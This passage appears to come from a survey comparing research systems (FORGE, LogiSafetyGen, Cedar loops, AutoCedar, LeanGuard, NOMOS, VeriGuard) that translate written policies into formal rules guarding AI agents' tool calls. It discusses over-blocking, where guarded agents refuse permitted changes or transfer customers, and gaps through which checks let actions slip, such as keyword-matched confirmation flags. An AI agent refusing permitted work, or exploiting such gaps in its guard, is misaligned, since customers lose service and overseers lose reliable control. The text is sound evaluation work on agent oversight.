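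Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of facts, which soon becomes too slow. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that this never underestimates the worst-case risk, though it can cause over-blocking. On recorded shell commands, their method blocked every transfer whose worst-case risk exceeded a 50% limit and no others. A method that assumed the facts were independent caught 70% of the transfers over the limit. The average check took about a fifth of a second.

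The researchers generated the probabilities for these tests at random and used the exact worst case as the right answer. The results therefore show that the shortcut is accurate, but not that it prevents real leaks. The method also assumes that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often. Over a long series of steps, the worst case can approach 100%, and the guard would then block everything.

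The threshold in this method is easier to defend than ShieldAgent's ε, because it limits the probability of breaking a rule. In the deletion example, ShieldAgent gave a score of −0.24 to an action that was certain to break the backup rule. However, this method requires people to write the policies in Datalog, a logic programming language, and to define by hand how each tool affects sensitive data. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that future versions could include uncertainty about specifications that a model has inferred. An extracted rule might then have a probability of being faithful to its source. They propose estimating the redaction tool's failure rate by testing it on examples with known answers. If it had no failures in 59 tests, the rate would be below about 5% with 95% confidence. Doing the same for extracted rules would require someone to compare a sample of them with the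 policy text, which neither Chen and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues did.

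## Translating policies into formal rule languages

Several groups have translated policies into languages with exact meanings, which makes an extracted rule easier to compare with its source. Each language makes some requirements easy to write and others awkward or impossible, so the choice of language partly determines which requirements the translation keeps. For example, almost every translation gives a different meaning to the rule that an agent needs the customer's agreement before it changes a booking.

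### Two patterns for the order of events

*Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) translates regulations into linear temporal logic, which ShieldAgent's formulas also use. Its system, LogiSafetyGen, takes rules from the EU's second payment services directive (PSD2), the HIPAA Security Rule on health information, and ETSI EN 303 645, a European security standard for internet-connected household devices. LogiSafetyGen uses these rules to build tests for agents and does not guard live tool calls.

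GPT-5-Mini first reduces each document to atomic rules and removes duplicates and irrelevant ones. It then has to write every remaining rule in one of two shapes. The first, called an operational restriction, forbids an action until a check has taken place:

`NOT ((NOT check) UNTIL action)`

"A UNTIL B" is true of a run if B happens at some step and A is true at every step before it. The part inside the outer brackets therefore describes a run in which the action happens without an earlier check, and the outer NOT forbids such runs. The second shape, called instruction adherence, requires a response to a trigger:

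`ALWAYS (trigger IMPLIES EVENTUALLY response)`

The traces below are invented. The first four test the rule that no cancellation may come before a confirmation, and the last three test the rule that an unlocked door must be locked again.

| Trace | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| confirm, cancel | Passes | The check came first |
| look up, cancel | Fails | No confirmation came before the cancellation |
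| look up | Passes | Nothing was cancelled |
| confirm, cancel, cancel | Passes | One confirmation covers both cancellations |
| unlock, lock | Passes | The response followed |
| lock, unlock | Fails | Nothing locked the door afterwards |
| unlock, unlock, lock | Passes | One response covers both triggers |

The fourth trace shows that the first formula is too weak if the policy requires a separate yes for each cancellation, and a model restricted to these two shapes can't write a stronger one. The formulas also ignore the arguments of a call, so confirming one booking and then cancelling another passes too. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they can check only the order of calls, and not, for example, whether a transfer is below a limit. In the airline's cancellation policy, they could therefore check the identification and confirmation rules, but not the 24-hour window or the insurance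 rule, which depend on data.

A live guard would also have a problem with the second shape, because when an agent unlocks a door, nobody can know yet whether the agent will lock it again. There is no point before a tool call at which the guard could detect a violation, but a test can check for one after the run is over.

After translation, a program drops every formula that names a function the tools don't have. Song and colleagues give the example of a model that writes `verify_user` when the real function is `check_auth`. The filter guarantees that the remaining formulas can run, but in cases like this it discards a genuine requirement over a wrong name. The paper does not report how many formulas the filter removed.

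All the researchers then reviewed each remaining formula independently, over three rounds, and kept only the 73.9% that everyone accepted. At least one reviewer therefore rejected roughly one formula in four, even though the formulas had already passed the filter and could take only two shapes. Song and colleagues still take the result as confirmation that the pipeline turns regulations into legally sound logic. The acceptance rate is a kind of precision, and the paper has no matching figure for recall because nobody listed the requirements in the three documents and checked which of them had become formulas. The paper does report 100% coverage of "safety-critical" functions, but this means only that the generated tests use every such function in the tools, of which there are between four and ten per domain.

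To build a test, a search program assembles a sequence of calls that satisfies every formula, and a language model rewrites the sequence as a user request that omits the safety steps. For example, a sequence that creates a user, verifies the user and grants access becomes a request to create a user and grant access. The researchers accepted 70.6% of these tests and kept 240. The tested models received the full regulation in their prompt and had to add the missing steps. In the household domain, GPT-5 passed 75% of the tests when the request listed the steps and 28% when the request gave only the goal.

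### Datalog and the history behind an action

Datalog, the logic programming language in which Solko-Breslin and colleagues wrote their policies, can express more about how an action came about. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use it in a live guard called FORGE. Suppose an agent reads an outside company's document, then a secret file, and then tries to send an email to an outside address. Their policy against this reads:

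```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph and links each event to the later events it may have influenced. The second and fourth rules refer to themselves, so a label passes along any number of links. The email inherits both labels, and the last rule blocks it.

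One of FORGE's rules for a coding agent requires a security scan to pass before the agent publishes code. Written using LogiSafetyGen's operational restriction pattern, the rule would allow an agent to scan the code, edit it and then publish it, because a scan came before publication. In FORGE's version, a scan counts for an edit only if it depends on that edit, so the unscanned edit blocks publication.

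Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so a missing fact can either allow or block an action, depending on how the translator phrases the rule. If nobody has labelled a file as sensitive, the email rule above allows it to leave the company. A rule that denies a call when there is `not HasApproval(a)` blocks the call if a record of approval is missing. Both phrasings can be reasonable readings of a sentence in a handbook.

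Users can write the Datalog themselves or have a language model translate their policy. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a model may omit a clause, add a rule the text does not support, or misrepresent a condition. They therefore apply two checks before a policy goes into service. The coverage check tests whether every relevant requirement has at least one rule, and the faithfulness check tests whether every rule has a basis in the source. These checks address the right problems, but the paper's three research questions concern compliance, task success and overhead, not translation accuracy.

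The paper includes part of the translated airline policy. One rule blocks a cancellation if the customer claims to have booked by mistake, the agent has looked up the reservation, and no ground for cancelling applies to it. On its own, this rule would allow cancellations for any other invalid reason, as well as cancellations by an agent that had never looked up the reservation. The full policy has several dozen rules, and others may block these cases. Customers in the benchmark's tasks do claim to have booked by mistake, so whoever wrote the rule may have had the tasks in mind as well as the policy.

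FORGE's confirmation rule is weaker than the source policy, which requires the customer to say yes to the details of a particular change. As the appendix explains, FORGE's rule accepts a yes anywhere in the customer's earlier messages, even if it concerned a different reservation. A customer who agrees to a seat upgrade would therefore also satisfy the rule for a later cancellation of another trip.

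Palumbo and colleagues tested the finished policies on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, with the original policy text still in the agent's prompt. The figures are percentages, first without FORGE and then with it.

| Domain | Agent | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5 → 86.0 | 64.0 → 72.0 |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 63.0 → 77.5 | 34.0 → 62.0 |
| Airline | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5 → 81.0 | 76.0 → 68.0 |
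| Retail | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.4 → 89.0 | 77.2 → 78.9 |
| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 82.9 → 86.0 | 64.0 → 67.5 |
| Retail | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5 → 87.3 | 74.6 → 77.2 |

Averaged over the three agents, pass^1 rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline domain and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 airline combinations of task and agent. The success rate on those 33 rose by 31.1 points, which accounts for the whole airline gain. Gemini's pass^4 fell by eight points, or four tasks, and it is hard to tell whether this was due to chance or to wrongly blocked calls.

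The overall rise in success is some evidence that the rules don't block much that the policy permits, since heavy over-blocking would have lowered success, as it did for two of the three agents that Kang and colleagues tested with ToolGuard. But the rise doesn't establish that the rules are faithful to the policy. The weak confirmation rule can lower the score only if a simulated customer agrees to one change and the agent then makes another. Palumbo and colleagues also left out the telecom domain, because the best published score there is above 98%. Most of the telecom requirements that Kang and colleagues counted are duties to act at a particular point, which a rule that only denies actions can't enforce.

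### A medical policy in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services for deciding who may do what in an application. Each request specifies a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource and some context. A policy is a set of `permit` and `forbid` rules, and Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` applies and no `forbid` does.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, built a loop that writes Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a policy document. A program first derives a schema from the tool descriptions to fix the names the rules may use. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts the rules. Cedar's software checks them for errors that can be found without running them, such as a misspelled name or a conflict between rules, and returns any errors to the model for up to three more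 attempts. A second check uses two calls to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash to assess whether the rules match the meaning of the text. The paper does not report how often either check found a fault.

Hong and colleagues created the test policy for MedAgentBench, a set of tasks on electronic medical records that has no safety rules of its own. They had GPT-5.2 draft a policy, expanded it to 88 rules through a hazard analysis, and wrote guards by hand for 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues put the same policy through their loop and replayed recorded agent runs against the result. The runs came from agents with plain web requests as tools, agents with purpose-built tools, and agents with both purpose-built tools and the hand-written guards. The last column below is calculated from the published totals.

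| Recorded runs | Tools | Blocked, runs with a write | Blocked, runs without a write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | Web requests | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
| Ordinary tasks | Purpose-built | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| Ordinary tasks | With hand-written guards | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |
| Adversarial tasks | Web requests | 34 of 34 | 2 of 16 |
| Adversarial tasks | Purpose-built | 33 of 33 | 8 of 17 |
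| Adversarial tasks | With hand-written guards | 32 of 32 | 10 of 17 |

The Cedar rules blocked 94% to 100% of the ordinary runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the Cedar rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written guards do. The guards had left no violations of the 23 rules they enforced, so on this reading, whatever Cedar blocked in those runs must violate some other part of the policy.

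The numbers are equally consistent with over-blocking. These are ordinary tasks, and a guard that refused every write would score 100%. One rule comes close to this by forbidding any write unless the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user has confirmed in the most recent message. This rule and a second one that reads the same flag each fired 416 times. The six sets contain 358 runs with a write, so the confirmation requirement alone could explain nearly all of these blocks. If the recorded agents had nobody to ask, they could not have met the requirement, even if their entries were correct. In live use, an agent might ask for confirmation, receive it and continue, in which case the rule would work as intended. Mondl and colleagues state that they measured enforcement coverage and not usefulness, so the replay can't separate the two cases.

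The last column is another reason for doubt. Mondl and colleagues write that runs without a write can't be blocked, yet their totals imply that the rules stopped 94 of the 216 such runs by agents with purpose-built tools on ordinary tasks. Some of the rules apply to reading. One forbids any tool call straight after an error, which would also stop a corrected search. Another turns the instruction to retrieve only what is needed into a limit of 50 records per query, a number the researchers chose themselves.

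It is also unclear whether the loop covered more of the policy text than the hand-written guards did. The paper doesn't report how many of the 88 rules the Cedar policy represents. Its appendix contains 39 `forbid` rules, of which 19 are attributed to the policy text and cite 17 different clauses. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the other 20 from the program code of Hong and colleagues' tools, to make the comparison fair. A comment in the appendix counts 56 points in the policy text instead of 88 rules, so a clause may contain more than one rule, and the 17 clauses can't be compared directly with the 23 rules covered by the hand-written guards. Four of the policy text's eight sections have no Cedar rules, because they concern matters such as how the agent presents itself and explains its clinical reasoning. Anything the translation leaves out is allowed, because the Cedar policy begins with a rule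 that permits everything.

Combining rules from the policy text and the tool code left agents only one way to place a routine order for a service such as a test, which was to leave the priority blank. The rule from the policy text forbids marking an order as urgent ("stat") unless the user asked for urgency, and the rule from the tool code requires any priority the agent gives to be "stat". The rule from the tool code fired 280 times. A check for contradictions would probably not flag the two rules, because an order with no priority satisfies both.

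Cedar's lack of memory shapes the translation too. It judges each request separately, so it can't look back at the conversation. Ordinary code has to do that and pass the results to Cedar as yes-or-no flags. This is the rule on allergies, slightly simplified:

```
forbid(principal, action, resource)
when {
  context.tool == "post_medication_request" &&
  !context.session.user_confirmed_allergy_check
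};
```

The rule is clear enough for a doctor to approve at a glance. But the flag comes from code that searches the user's earlier messages for a pattern of words such as "allergy", "checked", "reviewed" and "none". Depending on how the pattern combines these words, a message about having checked the patient's blood pressure might count as an allergy check. Cedar checks the rule but not the code behind the flag, where most of the interpretation happens.

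Comments in the appendix record some translation errors that had already been fixed. An earlier rule on urgency blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for them. An earlier rule on privacy listed forbidden purposes and so accepted others, such as research, although the policy allows only patient care. An earlier limit on queries listed particular numbers and so let through others that the policy forbids. The comments don't show whether a person or a critic found these errors.

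### Comparing a translation with a reference policy

Block rate alone doesn't show whether a policy is thorough or overly strict, but comparing the policy with a correct one does. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for access control in general, such as who may read a file, rather than for agents specifically. Its system, AutoCedar, also uses a language model to write Cedar, but it first settles what the requirements mean.

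AutoCedar's running example is a musician who shares an album. Band members may download any track, the producer "may also download any track", and nobody may download a track under embargo. The producer rule can mean that being the producer is another way to get access, or that a band member must also be the producer to get access. AutoCedar has the model record its reading in a map. Each way of getting access is a branch with its own conditions, and a restriction such as the embargo applies to every branch. The airline's cancellation policy would have four branches, one for each ground for cancelling, so the grounds would not become requirements that must all be met. The unused-trip rule would restrict all four branches.

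The model also writes each condition as a short piece of Cedar, and a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves the map and the conditions one at a time. Ordinary software then combines them into floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the final policy must allow. A ceiling is a set that contains everything it may allow. If L contains the requests in any floor, P those that the policy permits and U those inside every ceiling, the policy has to satisfy

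L ⊆ P ⊆ U

If the document states that it lists every way to get access, L and U are the same and the policy has no leeway. Otherwise, requests that fall between L and U may be granted or denied.

The model writes the policy only at this stage, and Cedar's symbolic compiler then compares it with the target over all possible requests. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule by hand, the compiler produced a counterexample in which a producer downloads an embargoed track, and the system instructed the model to tighten the policy. If the policy had refused a request inside a floor, the system would have instructed the model to loosen it. The target stays fixed during this stage, so the model can't pass by changing the requirements. A generic check for conflicts would have missed the deletion, because the policy is still consistent without the embargo rule.

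To measure accuracy, Vatsa and colleagues built 200 cases from 43 application areas. They began with structured specifications, compiled each into a gold Cedar policy with ordinary software, and had a language model rewrite the specification as prose. They then gave the prose and the correct schema to AutoCedar and to the same model, GPT-6-Luna, prompted directly. A policy counted as correct only if it permitted exactly the same requests as the gold policy.

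| Method | Finished | Equivalent to the gold policy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 200 | 132 (66.0%) |
| AutoCedar | 197 | 178 (89.0%) |

A policy can fail this standard by being too permissive or too strict, so one that refused every write would fail. The 19 finished policies that differed from gold had all satisfied their own targets, so each error came from misreading the text, not from writing the code. In 17 of them, the target required the policy to allow something that the gold policy denies. The other two were only too strict. A reviewer with limited time should therefore look first for permissions that are too broad, at least on texts like these.

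Real policies would probably give lower scores. The prose came from specifications that were already complete and consistent, and Vatsa and colleagues note that it is more explicit than real requirements documents. They also gave both methods the right vocabulary. When a model has to choose its own vocabulary, it can make errors that no later check will find. If it records "band member" as a role, a member of any band can download the album. The better schema links each album to its own band, and a reviewer of the schema has to notice the difference.

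A second experiment tested this harder task on requirements from three real documents, for course registration, conference management and health records. AutoCedar and direct prompting each had to create a schema, and Vatsa and colleagues tested the results on 316 access requests, using correct answers they had derived from another group's annotations. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly, so its main weakness was the roughly one request in seven that it could not express. Direct prompting could express 253 and got 109 right. Most of the gap in correct decisions comes from the health records, where the direct policy used such broad categories that it decided only 51 of 189 requests correctly. On the other two documents, it was right about 58 of the 64 requests it could express.

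The paper also reports that AutoCedar succeeded on all 221 tasks of another benchmark, CedarBench. The system was given a finished target for each task, so the result shows that the model can write Cedar to a specification but doesn't show whether it can read policies. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

### Letting people correct the draft

The guard in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. A language model drafted rules from the retail, airline and telecom policies of τ²-bench, and people reviewed and corrected them. The final set has 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines. The paper does not report what the reviewers changed or how many drafts were wrong, which a company would need to know to decide how much review to pay for.

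LeanGuard's rules can require that something happened at some earlier point or at the previous relevant event, or that a condition has held ever since an event. They can also count only events for the same customer or order, so looking up one order doesn't satisfy a requirement to look up another. LogiSafetyGen's patterns can't make this distinction. If a rule needs data that is missing or malformed, the guard blocks the call.

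LeanGuard's confirmation rule is much stricter than FORGE's, although both are based on the airline's sentence about obtaining an explicit yes. In LeanGuard, the customer's yes must match the exact call, its arguments and the current state of the database, and it can be used only once. Only LeanGuard protects a customer who agrees to one change if the agent then tries to make another. In the tests, a language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded the customer's agreement incorrectly.

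Sankar and colleagues prove that the guard allows a call exactly when the rules, as formally defined, allow it. The proof would hold even if a rule misstated the airline's policy. The researchers disclose that two of the 45 rules are stricter than the source. One limits how often an agent may modify a retail order, and the other concerns the customer's identity in telecom. The guard stopped 1,702 calls, 164 of them solely because of these two rules.

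The tests used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid, and with it they carried out none, as the proof guarantees. Task success was 72.7% without the guard, 68.9% when the guard only refused the call, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% is small enough to be due to chance. It came from retail, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while success rose slightly in the other two domains. The stricter retail rule may have contributed, though the paper doesn't test this.

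Because the rules were in Lean, a program could also search for a permitted version of a blocked call. It found one for 88 of the 252 calls that the guard had blocked because of a wrong argument, usually by redirecting the refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran this search afterwards on recorded calls, so the agents never received the suggestions.

The rules cover only what Sankar and colleagues considered enforceable at a tool call, and the researchers did not count the requirements they left out. They had Qwen3.8-27B check the conversations for violations of the original policy. It flagged 88 conversations from the runs with hints, although the guard had approved every call in them. Some flags were wrong, such as those for 18 activations of phone roaming, where the model could not see the record showing that the customer was abroad. Others concerned requirements that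 had no Lean rule, including a limit on the total amount of extra data a telecom customer may buy, a duty to collect every item before processing an exchange, and limits on when to transfer a customer to a human. This method can find an omitted requirement only if an agent breaks it during the test.

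## Checking extracted rules before they are enforced

The LeanGuard paper does not specify what was wrong with its draft rules, but *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) counts the faults in its own. Its system extracts rules from the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, then runs a few simple checks on each rule. Without rereading the policy, these checks found that more than a third of the candidate airline rules were defective.

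### From a sentence to a rule

NOMOS works in four passes:

1. Parse: ordinary software divides the policy into clauses and notes which section each came from.
2. Extract: a language model turns the clauses into candidate rules.
3. Resolve: software checks every candidate, then repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. Materialize: software writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences, plus a log of every repair and rejection.

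Only the second pass uses a language model, a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters.

Each rule names a predicate and the tools it applies to. A rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while the predicate is true, or a precondition, which blocks a call until the predicate is true. As in Datalog, a missing fact is treated as false, so a prohibition allows the call and a precondition blocks it. NOMOS therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

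The model can choose only from a fixed set of 34 predicates, which people wrote for the airline, retail and telecom domains. Each predicate comes with code that checks whether it is true, a list of the tools that can clear it, and a list of the arguments it reads. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a prohibition that uses the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy` and guards the tool `update_reservation_flights`.

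The model must also write every rule as "block when" followed by a condition from the list. Software then determines from the condition whether the rule is a prohibition or a precondition. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely, and in one domain some of them were inverted, blocking what the policy permits. Yu and colleagues report that this error disappeared with the closed vocabulary. For example, the airline's cancellation clause permits cancellation on any of four grounds, so a guard must block it when none of them applies. The vocabulary already contains `cancellation_ineligible` for this case, so the model only has to select it.

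That also means a person had written the logic for the four grounds before the extraction began. ToolGuard can mishandle an "or" when it splits a clause, but here the "or" is in hand-written code, and the model links a sentence to that code and to a tool. Yu and colleagues disclose this preparation, but their cost comparison lists only 40 model calls for the compiled rules and leaves out the work of writing the vocabulary. A company with a different policy would have to write its own vocabulary first.

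Because the model's output varies from run to run, NOMOS extracts the rules five times and keeps each combination of rule type, predicate and tool that appears in at least three of the extractions. This filters out most occasional misreadings, but it makes frequent ones more likely to be kept than they would be with a single extraction. If extractions are independent, a misreading with a 20% chance of appearing in each one is kept about 6% of the time, while one with an 80% chance is kept about 94% of the time.

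Many of the errors seem to recur across extractions. The vote rejected only three airline candidates and one retail candidate. Five airline candidates attached the insurance clause to the same wrong tool, and another five required the customer's confirmation to read data. The model probably made each of these mistakes once per extraction.

### Five kinds of broken rule

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail | Response |
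|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy it | No tool may run before authentication, including the tools that authenticate | 0 | 4 | Remove those tools from the rule |
| Demands confirmation for reading | The customer must approve a flight-status lookup | 5 | 0 | Keep only tools that change data |
| Reads an argument the tool lacks | The insurance rule guards the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 | Remove the tool from the rule |
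| Sets a condition nothing can satisfy | The airline agent must authenticate customers but has no tool for it | 5 | 0 | Reject the rule |
| Covers every tool | A rule on eligibility for compensation guards all tools | 11 | 2 | Reject the rule unless its condition is a general one |
| Total | | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 | |

The totals are 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones. Each percentage pools the candidates from five extractions of one policy, so a single mistake can count five times. After the rejections, the vote and the merging of duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. No candidate in either domain named a tool that doesn't exist.

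The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID from either an email address or a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated. But the agent needs `find_user_id_by_email` or `find_user_id_by_name_zip` to authenticate the customer, and the rule covered both tools. Every conversation begins unauthenticated, so enforcing the rule would have prevented the agent from authenticating anyone.

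The check looks up which tools can clear the predicate and takes them out of the rule:

guarded tools = T ∖ Enable(π)

Here T is the set of tools in the candidate rule, π is its predicate, and Enable(π) is the set of tools that can satisfy π. The final rule guards ten tools, including those for viewing and cancelling orders. It does not block the two authentication tools, and the logged reason is "tool satisfies the condition it would be blocked by".

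The other checks also compare lists of names, so they take milliseconds and need neither a solver nor a language model. The analyser that Mondl and colleagues used can also find rules that never have any effect, but it works only on rules written in Cedar. NOMOS repeats most of its checks whenever it loads a rule file, so they also cover rules edited by hand.

Rules extracted by stronger models also need checking. Yu and colleagues also had a frontier model, which they do not name, extract the airline rules. Six of its 91 candidate rules checked an argument that the tool does not have. One of its finished rules required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could run, but none of those tools can authenticate a customer. The check at loading removed that rule.

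To test what happens without the checks, the researchers ran a new extraction, froze its candidate rules and switched the checks off. In the results below, a broken rule is one that can never work as intended.

| Checks in use | Airline rules | Broken | Retail rules | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All except self-blocking | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| All except missing arguments | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
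| All except impossible conditions | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| None, and no vote | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The zeros in the top row were guaranteed, because three of the checks remove the same three faults that define a broken rule. Voting stayed on in the middle three rows, so every broken rule there had won a majority. The new extraction produced eight and four rules, where the first had produced ten and five from the same model and policies, so voting over five extractions evidently doesn't make the result repeatable.

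### Replaying old conversations

A rule can pass all these checks and still forbid something that the policy allows. Yu and colleagues look for such rules by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent worked without a guard. They take the runs that the benchmark scored as successful and calculate, for each pair of rule and tool, the share of calls that the rule would have refused. Most calls in a successful run should be legitimate, so a high share suggests that the rule is wrong. They flag any pair with a share of 90% or more.

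The idea came from a rule in the telecom domain. The policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The extracted rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they make sense. In the replay, it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same rule also applied to the tool that reactivates a suspended phone line, where it was a sensible restriction and blocked none of 44 calls. The right repair was therefore to detach the rule from the payment request tool rather than delete it.

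This rule is backwards, and a closed vocabulary can't fully prevent that, since a model can still choose the wrong condition from the list.

The telecom rule is also the only one the replay has ever flagged, and the 90% threshold conveniently catches it. In the airline domain, the confirmation rule would have refused five of the six bookings in successful runs, and the rules together would have refused 31 of 43 flight changes, both below the threshold. Yu and colleagues attribute most of these refusals to agents that made two changes after a single yes, which the benchmark allows but the rule forbids. That explanation is reasonable, but the figures show how much wrongful blocking a 90% threshold could miss. The replay also can't assess a rule if no successful run calls its tool, as happened with the tool for sending travel certificates.

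### What the checks miss

The rule on basic economy misstates the policy, although it looked like the simplest of the rules. The airline forbids changing the flights of a basic economy booking but lets the customer change the cabin. A single tool makes both changes, and the rule blocks every call to it, so a customer who wants to pay for a better cabin on the same flight is refused. The rule is structurally valid, and the replay did not flag it.

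Yu and colleagues found the problem by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the refusals the replay had produced in successful runs. Of the 43 airline refusals, 15 came from this rule, and all 15 involved customers who wanted to change only the cabin. At least four were plainly wrong. In the other 11, the judge flagged a different problem with the call, such as how the agent had presented the price.

Comparing the extracted rules with human ones would not have exposed this mistake, because the reference set of 16 airline rules that the researchers wrote by hand also contains it, with the same predicate guarding the same tool. When they replayed both sets over the unguarded conversations, the reference set endorsed all 228 calls that the extracted rules refused.

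Two rules can also deadlock even when each is sound on its own. For example, one rule might block the order lookup until the agent has opened the customer's profile, while another blocks the profile until the agent has looked up the order. Each rule passes the self-blocking check because neither guards the tool that satisfies its own condition, but together they make both tools unusable. Yu and colleagues confirm that a file with two such rules loads without warning. A program could catch the deadlock by working out which tools an agent can reach from the start of a conversation. NOMOS compares rules with each other to find those that require contradictory statuses for the same tool, but it checks for deadlocks one rule at a time.

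NOMOS also does not check for clauses that produced no rule. The model extracted candidate rules from six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy. The finished retail rules do not cover where a refund may go, and they let a customer exchange an item for the identical item. FORGE's coverage check is meant to find such gaps, but its accuracy has not been measured.

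### Fewer violations, and fewer actions

The researchers tested the guard with an agent that ran on the same 26-billion-parameter model. They counted violations by checking every call that changed data against their hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop.

| Domain | Guard | Calls that changed data | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | None | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
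| Airline | NOMOS | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail | None | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
| Retail | NOMOS | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

In retail, the agent was almost as active with the guard as without it, so the drop in violations is a real improvement. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 were of the two clauses on refunds and exchanges that had no rule. Another 14 were of the confirmation clause, mostly because the extracted rule did not cover the tool for changing a customer's address.

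In the airline domain, the number of changes fell by two thirds, and the guard refused 226 attempts. The agent's pass^1 rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though this could be chance. The rise in its pass^4, from 21.2% to 34.4%, is probably not due to chance. Yu and colleagues conclude that the guard gives the agent a chance to plan again when it violates a rule.

The guarded agents may have scored well by making few changes, even when changes were permitted. Kang and colleagues count 24 of the 50 airline tasks in which the correct response is to withhold a forbidden change, so an agent that never changed a booking could score up to 48%. The guarded agent scored 47.6%. A second agent, based on Llama 3.3 70B, improved from 22.8% to 46.8% with the guard while making only 28 changes in 250 conversations. If Kang and colleagues' count applies here, the agent can have succeeded in at most 28 of the 130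 conversations that called for a permitted change. The paper doesn't report success on permitted and forbidden requests separately, so it's unclear whether customers with legitimate requests got what they asked for.

The violation rates also depend on how one reads the confirmation clause. The researchers' rules require a separate yes for every change. If one yes may cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the rates without a guard drop to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, and with the guard they are 2.6% and 5.3%. The guard still helps under this reading, but nearly half of the airline's original violations no longer count as violations.

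The strict reading can be hard on customers too. In one conversation, a customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's tool call failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the guard blocked the call because the failed attempt had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent apologised and transferred the customer to a human.

Yu and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge a sample of 160 calls, and it agreed with their hand-written rules only about half the time. They traced 43 of the 77 disagreements to differing interpretations of the confirmation clause, 30 to mistakes by the judge, and three to gaps in their own rules, and left one unresolved. When given the whole policy, the judge also flagged changes that the hand-written rules do not cover, including a cancellation for a reason the insurance excludes.

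The hand-written rules can also serve as a guard. The agent's pass^1 was 42.8% with them, 47.6% with the extracted rules and 46.4% with the frontier model's rules. Only the gap between the extracted and hand-written rules was larger than chance would easily explain, and with 50 tasks the test could have missed a difference of several points. The result suggests that a small model can link clauses to ready-made predicates about as well as a person can, but it doesn't show whether the model could manage without those predicates.

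### Proving the code against a contract

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard by requiring a mathematical proof that the guard's code meets a specification. The operator supplies a short request, for example that the agent must not email anyone outside the company. A language model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, and a separate prompt produces a list of logical statements the function should satisfy.

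Another prompt looks for ambiguities in the request, and the user settles them. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible reading. The model then generates tests and revises the code until the code passes, much as ToolGuard does. Finally, it rewrites the statements as a contract, which a verifier called Nagini tries to prove. The contract has the form

{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that whenever the conditions C_pre hold before the function p runs, the conditions C_post hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model receives the verifier's error and tries again. A proof is much stronger than a set of tests because it covers every possible input.

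A policy might require a manager's written approval for refunds over $500. The contract might then state that the function must return "deny" if the amount exceeds 500 and there is no written approval. If the code mistakenly checks for amounts over 5,000, the proof fails and exposes the error. But if the model overlooked the word "written" when it read the policy, the contract and the code both accept spoken approval, and the proof still succeeds.

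This is a serious risk in VeriGuard because the contract has no independent source. A language model derives it from the same request as the code, and in later rounds the prompt for revising the statements also includes the existing code. A mistake in the code can therefore carry over into the contract that is supposed to catch it. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only as good as the contract and that the user has to confirm that the contract expresses what they want, but nobody does this when the system runs without a user.

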